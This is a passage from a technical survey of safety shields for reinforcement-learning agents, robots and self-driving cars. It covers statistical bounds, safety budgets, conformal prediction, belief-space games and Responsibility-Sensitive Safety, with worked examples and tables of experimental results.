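The monitors in µlearning discard a model after a single contradiction, but with a noisy sensor that contradiction could be an error. Feng and colleagues accept a small probability $\varepsilon$ that a bound is wrong. Suppose $\varphi$ is known to be zero, and the train measures its deceleration $n$ times during full braking. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

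$$\underline{\theta} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\bar{m} - z_\varepsilon \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

is too high with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Here $\bar{m}$ is the average measurement and $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$.

For $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, $z_\varepsilon$ is about 5.2. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a single reading of 5 metres per second squared gives a bound of only 0.48, which is useless if the train already has a bound of 0.5. Twenty-five readings with the same average raise the bound to about 0.90. Accepting a risk of $10^{-3}$ would raise it to 0.94, but this multiplies the risk by 10,000 and shortens the stopping distance by only another 2 metres.

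If $\varphi$ is also unknown, the system can cancel it out by subtracting readings taken under different commands. Other unknowns, such as the slope of the track, vary with position, so Feng and colleagues assume a limit $k$ on how much the slope's effect can change per metre. A measurement taken 100 metres away gives a bound that is looser by $100k$. Averaging many readings reduces the noise but also brings in more distant ones.

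### The safety budget

Each new bound costs some probability of error, and the system pays for it from a safety budget $\varepsilon$. If the updates have error probabilities $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \ldots$, then

$$\Pr(\text{any bound is wrong}) \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \cdots \le \varepsilon.$$

The system skips any update that would exceed the remaining budget. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its latest bounds and continues to protect the agent.

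A learned inference policy decides when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements. Its inputs can include where and when the system took each measurement, but not the measured value, because a policy with access to the values could keep only the favourable ones. Suppose each of 20 readings independently has a 5% chance of giving a bound that is too optimistic. If the policy picked the most optimistic reading, its bound would be too optimistic with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, about 64%.

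The system may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle either. A high reading loosens the shield, which affects where the train ends up. The train's later position therefore carries information about the reading, and a policy that observes the position could use it to pick favourable measurements indirectly. Within one cycle, the system can safely use the same measurement several times.

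Feng and colleagues prove that if the agent starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, with correct initial bounds, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. As long as all the bounds are correct, the proof about the hybrid system guarantees a safe action and a safe next state. A violation therefore requires a wrong bound, which has probability at most $\varepsilon$. The guarantee has no time limit, because the train adds no statistical risk when it acts on a bound whose chance of error is already counted in $\varepsilon$.

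The theorem also requires the equations and the description of the noise to be correct. If the sensor always reads 0.5 metres per second squared too high, the estimate of $\theta$ will be 0.1 too high, however many readings are averaged. The unknown constants must not change over time either. If $\theta$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after the shield has learned the higher value, a train that starts braking 44 metres before the end point passes it at about 13 metres per second.

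### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues compared their adaptive shields with fixed shields and with no shield in four simulated tasks. They averaged three training runs in each setting:

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
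| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any crashes in training or testing. The agents in the other two groups also received the estimates as inputs, so extra information does not explain why the adaptive agents did better than those with fixed shields.

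The first train had a sensor with uniformly distributed errors. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known variance, gave bounds so cautious that the return was 5.4, no better than with the fixed shield. Hoeffding's inequality, which also uses the limit on the size of the errors, gave the return of 7.0 in the table.

On the varied tracks, the best use of the measurements depended on the sensor. On the tracks with the precise sensor, where the slope changed quickly, updating the bounds at every step earned 9.6 and updating every 20 steps earned 8.5. On the smoother tracks with the noisy sensor, updating at every step earned 6.4 and updating every 20 steps earned 8.7. The learned policy earned 9.1 in both settings, so it adapted well without always beating the best simple rule.

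The robot had to cross a river by a bridge whose position it did not know. It could observe the bridge only from nearby, with its lamp on. The robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, it never crossed, because it could not become sure enough where the bridge was.

These shields required some expert work. The four tasks produced 32 statements to prove, and KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with trivial help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove the other five in under an hour. Running the shields took at most 15% of training time.

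### When caution prevents learning

The robot could find the bridge because walking along the bank was safe. An agent that must take a risk to get information may never get it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in finite environments where the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The method estimates the probabilities during training and normally recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

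At first, the cautious version of the shield classifies nearly every action as too risky and allows only those close to the safest. Later, it may still block an action just because the agent has rarely tried it. The agent then gathers no data about that action, so the shield keeps blocking it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores at random, which it does on 5% of steps. This helps the agent find better routes, but violations can then occur during training.

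In a task with a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one, the shielded agent's final policy was always safe, while an agent trained without a shield ended 40.1% of episodes unsafely. In a task of avoiding a randomly moving aircraft, however, the shielded policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, compared with 7.3% without a shield. The agent had found an imperfect route early, and the shield kept it there because the alternatives were less explored and so looked more dangerous.

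*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also adapts to unknown physical parameters, but its guarantee is weaker than Feng and colleagues'. If its shield finds no action that passes its safety check, it picks the safest one from a random sample. Its theorem limits the average rate of safety costs, so the total can keep growing as the agent runs.

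### How risk adds up over episodes

The budget covers a single run, so an agent that starts each episode in a new environment needs a new budget each time. With a budget $\varepsilon$ per episode, the probability of at least one violation in $N$ episodes is at most $N\varepsilon$. The aircraft in the case study trained for 400,000 steps in episodes of up to 40 steps, which is 10,000 episodes if each ran to full length. At $10^{-7}$ per episode, the total risk is at most 0.1%. After ten million episodes, the bound would reach 1 and no longer limit the risk for the fleet or training run as a whole.

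Larger budgets can lead to crashes. On the smooth tracks with the noisy sensor, a budget of 10% per episode led to an average of 124 crashes during training. A budget of 0.1% led to one crash across three training runs, and $10^{-5}$ led to none. The aircraft had no crashes even at 10%, and its return rose from 6.6 to 10.1. Part of that gain may come from a reward for identifying cooperative intruders, which a larger budget makes easier.

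### Deciding that an intruder is cooperative

The aircraft task applies the budget to another agent's behaviour. If the intruder follows the rules of a collision avoidance system, it never accelerates towards the altitude of the agent's aircraft. Otherwise the shield must treat it as an adversary. The agent receives one signal from radio contact after 5 seconds and another from the intruder's flight path after 10 seconds. For a non-compliant intruder, each signal has a probability of $10^{-4}$ of wrongly indicating compliance.

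Relying on one signal would carry a risk of $10^{-4}$, which is 1,000 times the risk budget of $10^{-7}$. Two independent signals are both wrong with probability $10^{-8}$, so the agent can rely on them together and make a gentler avoidance manoeuvre. But if the same fault could cause both errors, the risk might be as high as $10^{-4}$.

A hostile pilot could also deliberately answer the radio and fly considerately for ten seconds, which would make both signals wrong every time. The aircraft meet 40 seconds into the encounter, so the pilot would still have half a minute to change course. The non-compliant intruders in the simulation never tried this deception, because each chose an acceleration at the start and kept it.

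## Relaxing a shield with predictions of other agents

A car that merges into a roundabout in front of another driver relies on that driver to slow down a little. A worst-case shield has to block the merge if the driver could instead speed up and force a collision. Even if the driver has behaved well so far, the shield cannot rule out that they will force a collision later. Designers who want the car to merge have to accept a weaker guarantee, which covers only what the driver is likely to do.

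The methods for this share one mechanism. At each step, a prediction selects a set $\hat D$ of likely moves from the set $D$ of physically possible ones, and the system computes or looks up the shield for $\hat D$. When the predictions get worse, $\hat D$ grows again, if necessary to all of $D$. Since taking moves away from the opponent never shrinks the winning region,

$$\hat D \subseteq D \;\Rightarrow\; W(D) \subseteq W(\hat D).$$

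The agent may now enter states that are in $W(\hat D)$ but not in $W(D)$, where the real opponent can force a crash. Suppose the opponent in the distance game can play 0 or 1 but is predicted to play 0. At distance 2, the relaxed shield allows −1. If the opponent then plays 1, the agent crashes before the shield can widen the predicted set.

### Confidence in a model of human choice

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, flew a small quadcopter through a room where a person was walking. Their model gives each action $u$ of the person the probability

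$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}},$$

where $Q(x,u)$ measures how well the action serves the person's presumed goal, such as reaching a door by a short path. If $\beta$ is zero, all actions are equally likely. If it is large, the person almost always takes the best one.

Fisac and colleagues treat $\beta$ as confidence in the model, though researchers usually read it as the person's rationality. Someone who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but a model that doesn't include the spill predicts that person's path badly. The robot therefore keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every observed step.

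Suppose a person can walk on, step aside or turn back, with $Q$ equal to 0, −1 and −2 respectively, and $\beta$ is either 0 or 3. A robot that gives $\beta = 3$ a probability of 90% predicts a 3.5% chance that the person turns back. This chance falls to 1.5% if the person walks on and rises to 15% if the person steps aside. A planner that ignored outcomes with a probability below 5% would start to guard against the person turning back after one sidestep.

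The quadcopter accepted a path only if the predicted probability of a collision was at most 1%. To save computing time, it used the highest probability at any single moment instead of the probability for the whole path. This can underestimate the risk, since a 1% risk at each of 20 moments can add up to as much as 20%. Fisac and colleagues rely on constant replanning to correct the error.

The method was tested with a simulated quadcopter on 48 recorded walks by 16 people. When people walked around a spill that the quadcopter did not know about, the adaptive version usually kept further away from them than versions with fixed high or low confidence, and it also arrived sooner. The recorded people could not react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that people don't react.

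*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a safety filter from the Isaacs equation. Its model treats a human driver as either a follower, who adapts to the robot car's plan, or a leader, who expects the car to adapt. The program estimates the role and $\beta$ together and discards very unlikely trajectories. The extremes of acceleration and steering in the remaining trajectories define $\hat D$, and the car looks up the matching unsafe set in a precomputed collection. When $\beta$ is low, almost every trajectory is plausible, so the car uses the full worst-case set again.

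In simulated merges at a roundabout, the filters overrode the car's planner on the following shares of time steps:

| Human driver | Worst-case filter | Relaxed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3% | 4.7% |
| Behaves roughly as modelled | 29.8% | 7.3% |
| Ignores the car and holds the controls constant | 42.1% | 41.7% |

Neither filter allowed a collision. When Tian and colleagues removed $\beta$ and always trusted the model, the car hit the inattentive driver in 25% of runs, so the confidence estimate clearly matters. But each result comes from only 20 runs, so having no collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%. The inattentive driver also wasn't trying to exploit the filter.

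### Regions around predicted paths

A designer can also do without a model of why people move. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) take any program that predicts paths and measure its errors on recorded paths. They use conformal prediction to turn these errors into circles around the predicted positions, which the robot avoids. Other researchers use conformal prediction to calibrate learned filters.

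The robot is guaranteed to be safe only if the circle contains the person at every step, and ensuring this takes far more data than ensuring it for a single step. Suppose each circle contains the person with probability 95%, and the trip has 20 steps. By the union bound, the probability that at least one circle misses the person is at most $20 \times 5\% = 100\%$, so the bound gives no guarantee. Even if the misses were independent, all 20 circles would contain the person only 36% of the time.

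For a joint guarantee of 95%, each step may fail with probability at most $5\%/20 = 0.25\%$, so each circle needs 99.75% coverage. With $K$ recorded paths, the radius for a step is the $p$-th smallest error, where

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-0.0025) \rceil.$$

There are only $K$ errors, so $p$ must not exceed $K$. This requires $(K+1) \times 0.0025 \ge 1$, which means at least 399 paths. With fewer, the radius is infinite and the robot has nowhere to go. With 399, the radius is the largest error in the data, so one erratic pedestrian can determine it.

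Lindemann and colleagues used 2,000 paths for a 20-step task, which makes each circle's radius the fifth-largest error. In 498 of 500 test cases, every circle contained the true position. This is well above the guaranteed 95% because the union bound is conservative. In a second test, a simulated car drove for 60 steps among pedestrians, but they calibrated for only 30 because their data was limited. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs.

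Scoring each recorded path by its largest error avoids the union bound, because a single radius then covers the whole path. 19 paths are enough for 95% coverage. But the circle for the next step has to be as large as the circle for the final step, where predictions are much worse.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds a shield from such regions and rebuilds it at every step. The robot moves on a grid and has only a rough estimate of its own position. The program predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next three steps and marks the cells that are too close as unsafe. It then searches backwards through the three steps for actions that are safe from every cell the robot might occupy. The radius of the regions comes from the 30 most recent prediction errors, and an adaptive rule like the one Huriot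 and colleagues use adjusts the required coverage depending on whether earlier regions contained the pedestrians.

On recorded data with 200 pedestrians, a robot with the adaptive shield kept its distance 95.1% of the time, compared with 93.1% for a shield computed as if the predictions were exact and 89.5% without a shield. The trip took 74 seconds with the adaptive shield and 40 seconds without a shield. Computing the shield added only 0.07 seconds per step.

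The guarantee covers the average over a long run, so a robot that is too close on 5% of steps still satisfies it. The search also stops after three steps, so the shield can allow an action that makes a collision on the fourth step unavoidable.

### Games in which the robot expects to learn

A car approaching someone who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider will know more in a second than it does now. A filter that ignores this has to prepare for everything both could do over the whole encounter. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, include the learning in the safety game. The state becomes $z = (x, b)$, where $x$ is the physical state and $b(\theta)$ is the probability the robot gives to each type $\theta$ of opponent. If $D_\theta$ is the set of moves available to type $\theta$, the opponent may use

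$$\hat D(z) = \bigcup_{\theta:\; b(\theta) \ge \epsilon} D_\theta(x),$$

the moves of all types whose probability is at least a threshold $\epsilon$. In its simplest form, the safety value then satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{ l(x),\; \max_u \min_{d \in \hat D(z)} V\big(F(z,u,d)\big) \Big\},$$

where $F$ updates both the physical state and the probabilities. A type that falls below the threshold is only set aside. If its probability rises again, its moves return immediately, and $V$ already takes this possibility into account. With $\epsilon = 0$ the game becomes the ordinary worst-case game.

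Both players now have a reason to influence the robot's beliefs. In one simulated encounter, the person alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements to keep their type ambiguous. The car swerved left, and the person moved to block it in a direction only a pedestrian could take. The car then passed on the other side, because a pedestrian could not get back quickly enough.

The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. Whenever the opponent makes a move, the robot must already have assigned a probability of at least $\epsilon$ to some type that could make that move.

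They tested this with opponents that respected the hypothesis and opponents that did not, in 1,000 runs each. The small version has five state variables and an accurate numerical solution, while the large one has 18 and needs neural networks. The table gives the share of runs that ended in failure:

| Version and opponent | Trust the likeliest type | Guard against all types | Belief game |
|---|---|---|---|
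| Small, respects the hypothesis | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Small, violates it | 16.4% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Large, respects the hypothesis | 40.7% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Large, violates it | 62.5% | 8.1% | 36.4% |

When the hypothesis held, the policy from the belief game was both safe and fast. In the small version, the car finished in 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds under the policy that guarded against all types. In the large version, the car crashed or ran out of time in 5.9% of runs under the belief game's policy, compared with 84.6% under the other policy.

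In the last row, where an opponent acts before the car has inferred that it might be a threat, the belief game failed more than four times as often as the policy that guarded against all types.

### Certifying a belief-space filter

In the large version, both the inference and the learned value function can be wrong, so the theorem does not cover that version's filter. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) measures how often this filter fails and derives a statistical guarantee from the result.

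The direct method draws $N = 20{,}000$ random starting points from the learned safe set, here the states with $V \ge 0.1$. It simulates ten seconds from each against an opponent trained to attack, and counts the failures, $k$. The certified failure rate is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le 10^{-5}.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true failure rate were $\varepsilon$. A filter with a failure rate above $\varepsilon$ would have $k$ or fewer failures in at most one test in 100,000. Hu counted 438 failures, which certifies that at least 97.34% of encounters are safe.

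Most of the failures happened because the opponent made a move outside the inferred set $\hat D$. This occurred in 475 runs, of which 338 (71%) ended unsafely, compared with 0.5% of the runs in which the inference held. Requiring $V \ge 0.7$ raised the certified rate to 98.7% by shrinking the safe set everywhere, even where the inference works well.

Hu's alternative, the Joint Inference-Safety Test, removes only the states where the inference is likely to fail:

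1. A classifier learns from a million simulated encounters to predict from the starting state whether the inference will hold throughout.
2. The trusted inference region consists of the states that are in the learned safe set and that the classifier accepts.
3. The direct method's test runs again, with all 20,000 starting points drawn from this region.

In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of states and misclassified 0.92%. Hu counted 107 failures in the trusted region, so the certified failure rate fell from 2.66% to 0.79% with the same number of verification runs. The inference had failed in 101 of those 107 cases, so better inference could still reduce the risk considerably.

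The car checks at the start of an encounter whether the state is in the trusted region. If it isn't, the car hands control to a human driver or switches to a more conservative filter that is certified for that state. To match the certified safety of the new method, the direct method needed a much smaller safe set and rejected many more encounters.

The 99.21% applies only to encounters that begin in the trusted region, with one fixed opponent, starting points drawn as in the test and a horizon of ten seconds. Hu argues that less aggressive opponents should not cause more failures, which is plausible because the test opponent had learned to keep the car uncertain about its type. However, the proof does not cover other opponents, and an opponent that learned to attack from the states the classifier wrongly accepts could cause more failures.

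### When other agents react to the relaxed shield

Prediction errors recorded around a cautious robot reflect how people respond to cautious driving. Once the shield relaxes, the robot drives differently, which changes how people move. Pedestrians who crossed calmly in front of a car that always stopped early may hurry or turn back when a car comes closer. The calibration from the recorded errors then no longer fits their behaviour. Lindemann and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the robot's motion does not affect how other agents move, and Hu makes a similar assumption.

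The problem can arise even without other agents. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for an aircraft that estimates its position on a taxiway from camera images. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every position in a conformal set. But a guarantee for each action would require calibration images from the positions that the shielded aircraft reaches.

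Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call the effect of other agents' reactions an endogenous distribution shift and recalibrate repeatedly as the robot's behaviour changes. They give conditions under which this process converges, but convergence does not make the earlier rounds safe. In simulations with two or three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% better than with other conformal methods.

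Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee for every round. The robot starts with a safety radius $r_0$ large enough to be safe, drives many times with the same plan, and measures the radius $q_j$ that would have been enough. Before it adopts a smaller radius, it adds a margin for the reaction to its new plan:

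$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

Here $\kappa$ limits how much other agents' deviation from the predicted path can grow for each metre by which the radius changes. If $q_j$ is below $r_j$, the smallest radius that satisfies the condition is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

In a simulation with six quadcopters, the radius started at 8 metres and the first measurement was 1.31 metres. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the next radius was $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6 = 3.82$ metres, and by the fifth update it was about 1 metre.

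In another simulation, a car met a pedestrian who moved away from it, which the path predictor did not expect. The new method met the 90% coverage target and settled at a radius of about 0.78 metres. Recalibrating without the extra margin let coverage fall to nearly zero in the early rounds. Methods that calibrated only once ended with a radius of about 0.54 metres and almost no coverage. The guarantee no longer applies when a pedestrian is outside the predicted region, though the pedestrian may not be in danger if, as here, they are moving away from the car.

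The method requires a safe initial radius, a known limit on how strongly other agents react, and many runs under each plan (1,000 per round in the pedestrian test). The proof that the radius settles also requires $\kappa$ to be below one third, so it does not cover the quadcopters. Above all, other agents' intentions must follow the same distribution in every round. An agent that reacts gradually to the robot fits these conditions, but one that waits for the radius to shrink and then changes its behaviour does not.

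### When an agent is predictable until it attacks

Adaptive calibration responds to such an agent only after the first miss, and the response may not last. In the shield of Sheng and colleagues, an error leaves the window after 30 steps. If a pedestrian lunges at the robot and then walks predictably for that long, almost no trace of the lunge remains. The long-run average can still meet its target even if the few misses happen when the robot is close.

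A relaxed shield could also keep a worst-case fallback reachable, so that the robot can switch to it as soon as a prediction fails. If the fallback has to work after any physically possible move, every allowed action must keep the state in $W(D)$ whatever the opponent does, which is already the condition for a safe action in the original worst-case game. The relaxed shield would then allow the same actions as the worst-case shield, and the predictions could only help the robot choose among them. A shield can allow more actions and still keep the fallback reachable only if the opponent's first unpredicted move is limited to some of the physically possible moves.

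In the earlier braking example, such a limit reduces the gap the car needs. At 10 metres per second, with brakes of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of 25 metres against strength 4 and 12.5 metres against strength 2. Suppose the other vehicle can reach strength 4, but always gives one second of warning, during which its strength is at most 2. If the car brakes fully at the warning, it covers 8 metres in that second and slows to 6 metres per second. It then needs another 9 metres against strength 4, so a gap of 17 metres is enough.

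One second of warning therefore shortens the gap the car needs by 8 metres. Belief-space games rely on such warnings to allow smaller gaps, and the inference hypothesis is the assumption that the warning always comes. If the other vehicle goes straight to strength 4 when the gap is 17 metres, the car hits it at almost 6 metres per second, even if the car brakes fully from the first moment.

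## Shields for vehicles and mobile robots among people

Most drivers and pedestrians neither cooperate with a robot nor try to hit it. They want to get somewhere, follow most of the rules, and sometimes make mistakes. A shield that treats them all as enemies can leave the robot with almost no useful actions.

### Boxed in on a motorway

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car surrounded by other cars on a multi-lane road. The car could not escape if the other drivers wanted to crash into it, so this state is outside the winning region against unrestricted opponents. A worst-case shield would have to keep the car from ever reaching such a state. Because any busy road with more than two lanes leads to such states, the shield would have to keep the car parked.

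Designers have tried four ways around this, which differ in what they let the other driver do:

| Design | What the other driver may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit–evasion filter | Anything the other car physically can | Few cars are close at once |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Brake and accelerate within agreed limits | Drivers stay within those limits |
| Set-based prediction | Anything that physics and traffic rules allow | Drivers obey those rules |
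| Shielding-aware planning | Anything the underlying shield covers | The shield's own conditions |

### A pursuit–evasion filter on a full-size car

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) tested the first design on traffic weaving, where two cars start side by side and have to swap lanes within a short distance. The filter is derived from the Isaacs equation for the relative motion of the two cars. The human driver is the opponent, and the human's car has the same limits on power, steering and grip as the robot car.

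The game includes the robot car's ability to react once it observes where the other car is going. It therefore forbids much less than a simpler method that would keep the robot car out of every place the other car could reach in the next few seconds, since these areas grow quickly.

The filter acts when the safety value $V$ falls to 5 centimetres. The robot car may then use only controls that keep $V$ from falling further, even if the other driver acts in the worst possible way. Among these controls, the program picks the ones that follow the planned path most closely. The relative motion has seven state variables, one more than the usual practical limit, so Leung and colleagues used a coarse grid of about 10 million points. Computing $V$ took about 70 hours.

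The robot car was a full-size research vehicle, but the other car was either a virtual car that a person steered by joystick or a radio-controlled model a tenth of the size. Average speeds were about 8 metres per second with the virtual car and 4 with the model. When the human driver cut across its path, the robot car avoided a collision and swerved less than it did with a filter that switches to full evasion.

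However, $V$ briefly fell below zero in all cases, which should be impossible if the model is right. While it was below zero, a driver who wanted a collision could have forced one. In the model, the robot car could change its steering instantly, but the real steering takes about two seconds to go from one extreme to the other.

Intervening earlier would not have been practical. $V$ was about 50 centimetres when the cars drove side by side at 8 metres per second, and it could drop to −30 centimetres within a few tenths of a second. A threshold above 50 centimetres would have blocked the lane swap even with a careful driver. With a threshold of only 5 centimetres, a human driver could already make the robot car swerve just by driving slightly off-centre in their own lane.

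Leung and colleagues concede that absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic. They suggest that where a collision may be unavoidable, a filter should minimise its severity, for example by preferring a glancing blow or a lower speed.

### Responsibility as an adversary model

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that assumes other drivers behave reasonably. It draws on the legal duty of care and expresses five rules mathematically: a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on the right of way, and it must be careful where visibility is limited and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

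For the first rule, let the car behind travel at speed $v_r$ and the car in front at $v_f$. The car behind may accelerate at up to $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$, and then brakes at $b_r$ or more. The car in front brakes at up to $b_f$. The safe distance is

$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the car behind and 8 for the car in front. During the reaction time, the car behind covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second. It then needs 55.125 metres to stop, while the car in front needs 25. The safe distance is therefore

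$$10.25 + 55.125 - 25 = 40.375 \text{ metres},$$

or about 40.4 metres.

The car behind must start to respond as soon as the distance becomes unsafe. After its reaction time, it must brake at the agreed rate until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Because the car behind brakes less hard than the car in front, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, and the formula prevents a collision in either case.

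The guarantee fails if the car in front brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. At 10, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the car behind hits it at about 6 metres per second. If the car in front hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the car behind hits it at about 14 metres per second. Reversing would also break the assumptions behind the formula.

The car behind cannot know how hard the car in front is able to brake, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits. A higher limit covers more emergencies but takes up more road. For cars 5 metres long that all keep the minimum distance at 20 metres per second, the trade-off looks like this:

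| Assumed braking in front (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32.0 | 1,940 |
| 8 | 40.4 | 1,590 |
| 10 | 45.4 | 1,430 |
| No limit | 65.4 | 1,020 |

RSS also avoids much of the difficulty of handling several opponents at once. A car computes an acceleration limit for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest one. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up to get away from someone behind it. If they did, a car between a fast follower and a braking leader might have no permitted action.

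Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer a proof to road tests because rare accidents take too long to measure. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to start again after any change to the software. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves in KeYmaera X that the RSS rules for following another car prevent collisions, and derives monitors that compare simulated driving with the model.

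### Blameless crashes

A car that follows the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) never causes a crash, but it can still be in one if someone else breaks them. If everyone follows the rules, there are no crashes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as breaking safety down into conditions that can be checked.

The game in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* has a similar structure, because the agent wins whenever the model is violated. The equivalent of such a win in RSS is that someone else is to blame. Suppose a driver cuts in 20 metres ahead of a car, with both travelling at 20 metres per second, and immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared. With the limits from the example, the car behind can respond as RSS requires and still hit the other car at about 13 metres per second, which may hurt the passengers in both cars even though the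 other driver is responsible.

The fifth rule narrows the gap between blame and harm by requiring a car to avoid accidents caused by others when it can. It cannot help a car that is boxed in. A designer who wants to prevent injuries as well as liability should therefore make the car keep more than the minimum distance wherever the drawbacks are small.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and points out that the line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a society accepts. Limits on reasonable behavior that suit drivers in one country may therefore be wrong in another.

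### Predicting everything the traffic rules allow

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, assume that other drivers may do anything physically possible that obeys certain traffic rules, such as the ban on reversing on a motorway. They compute all the road space each nearby car could occupy over the next few seconds. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, also account for road users who may be hidden from view.

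The learner can change lanes to the left or right, or stay in its lane. For each option, the program generates possible paths and adds full braking to the end of each. It masks the option if no path both stays clear of the predicted areas and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely. The added braking is only for this check, and the car never carries it out. If the program masks every option, an adaptive cruise control with its own safety proof takes over and keeps a safe distance from the car in front.

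Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested learners on 5.1 hours of recorded traffic from German motorways. For each task, they removed one car from the recording, and the learner had to drive from that car's first position to its last. They tried neural networks with and without memory of earlier steps:

| Learner | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, no shield | 1.3% | 95.0% |
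| Without memory, no shield | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| With memory, shielded | 0% | 87.5% |
| Without memory, shielded | 0% | 75.4% |

The recorded cars could not react to the learner, so one might hit the learner's car from behind. Krasowski and colleagues left out such scenarios. The zeros in the table therefore mean only that the shielded learners caused no collisions.

The shielded learners were especially cautious in dense traffic. If a car can speed up or slow down by 5 metres per second squared, its possible positions after 2.7 seconds span about 36 metres. When several cars are close together, these ranges cover most of the road. Drivers often make room for someone who wants to change lanes, but the prediction does not account for this.

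As with RSS, the safe distance depends heavily on the assumed limits. The learner's reward function assumes a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and braking of 11.5 metres per second squared for both cars. At 20 metres per second, the safe distance is then 6.4 metres, less than a sixth of the RSS distance in the example. If the car behind could brake at only 8 metres per second squared, it would hit the car in front in an emergency stop.

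Learners that trained without the shield and got it only for the test caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of cases, as often as the best learner that trained with it. Adding the shield only after training hurt performance much more in Brorholt and colleagues' cruise-control task, possibly because most of the motorway tasks required no lane change, so the shield rarely blocked actions the learner's strategy depended on. When Krasowski and colleagues removed the shield from learners that had trained with it, the learners collided in 23% to 27% of scenarios.

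Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff later extended the method to city intersections in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*.

### Planning around the shield

A car can keep a worst-case shield and still drive more efficiently if its planner accounts for the shield. Suppose overtaking now would save 3 seconds, but there is a 20% chance that the other driver drifts sideways and the shield triggers an emergency manoeuvre that loses 20 seconds. The attempt would lose 1.6 seconds on average, but a planner that ignores the shield would predict a gain.

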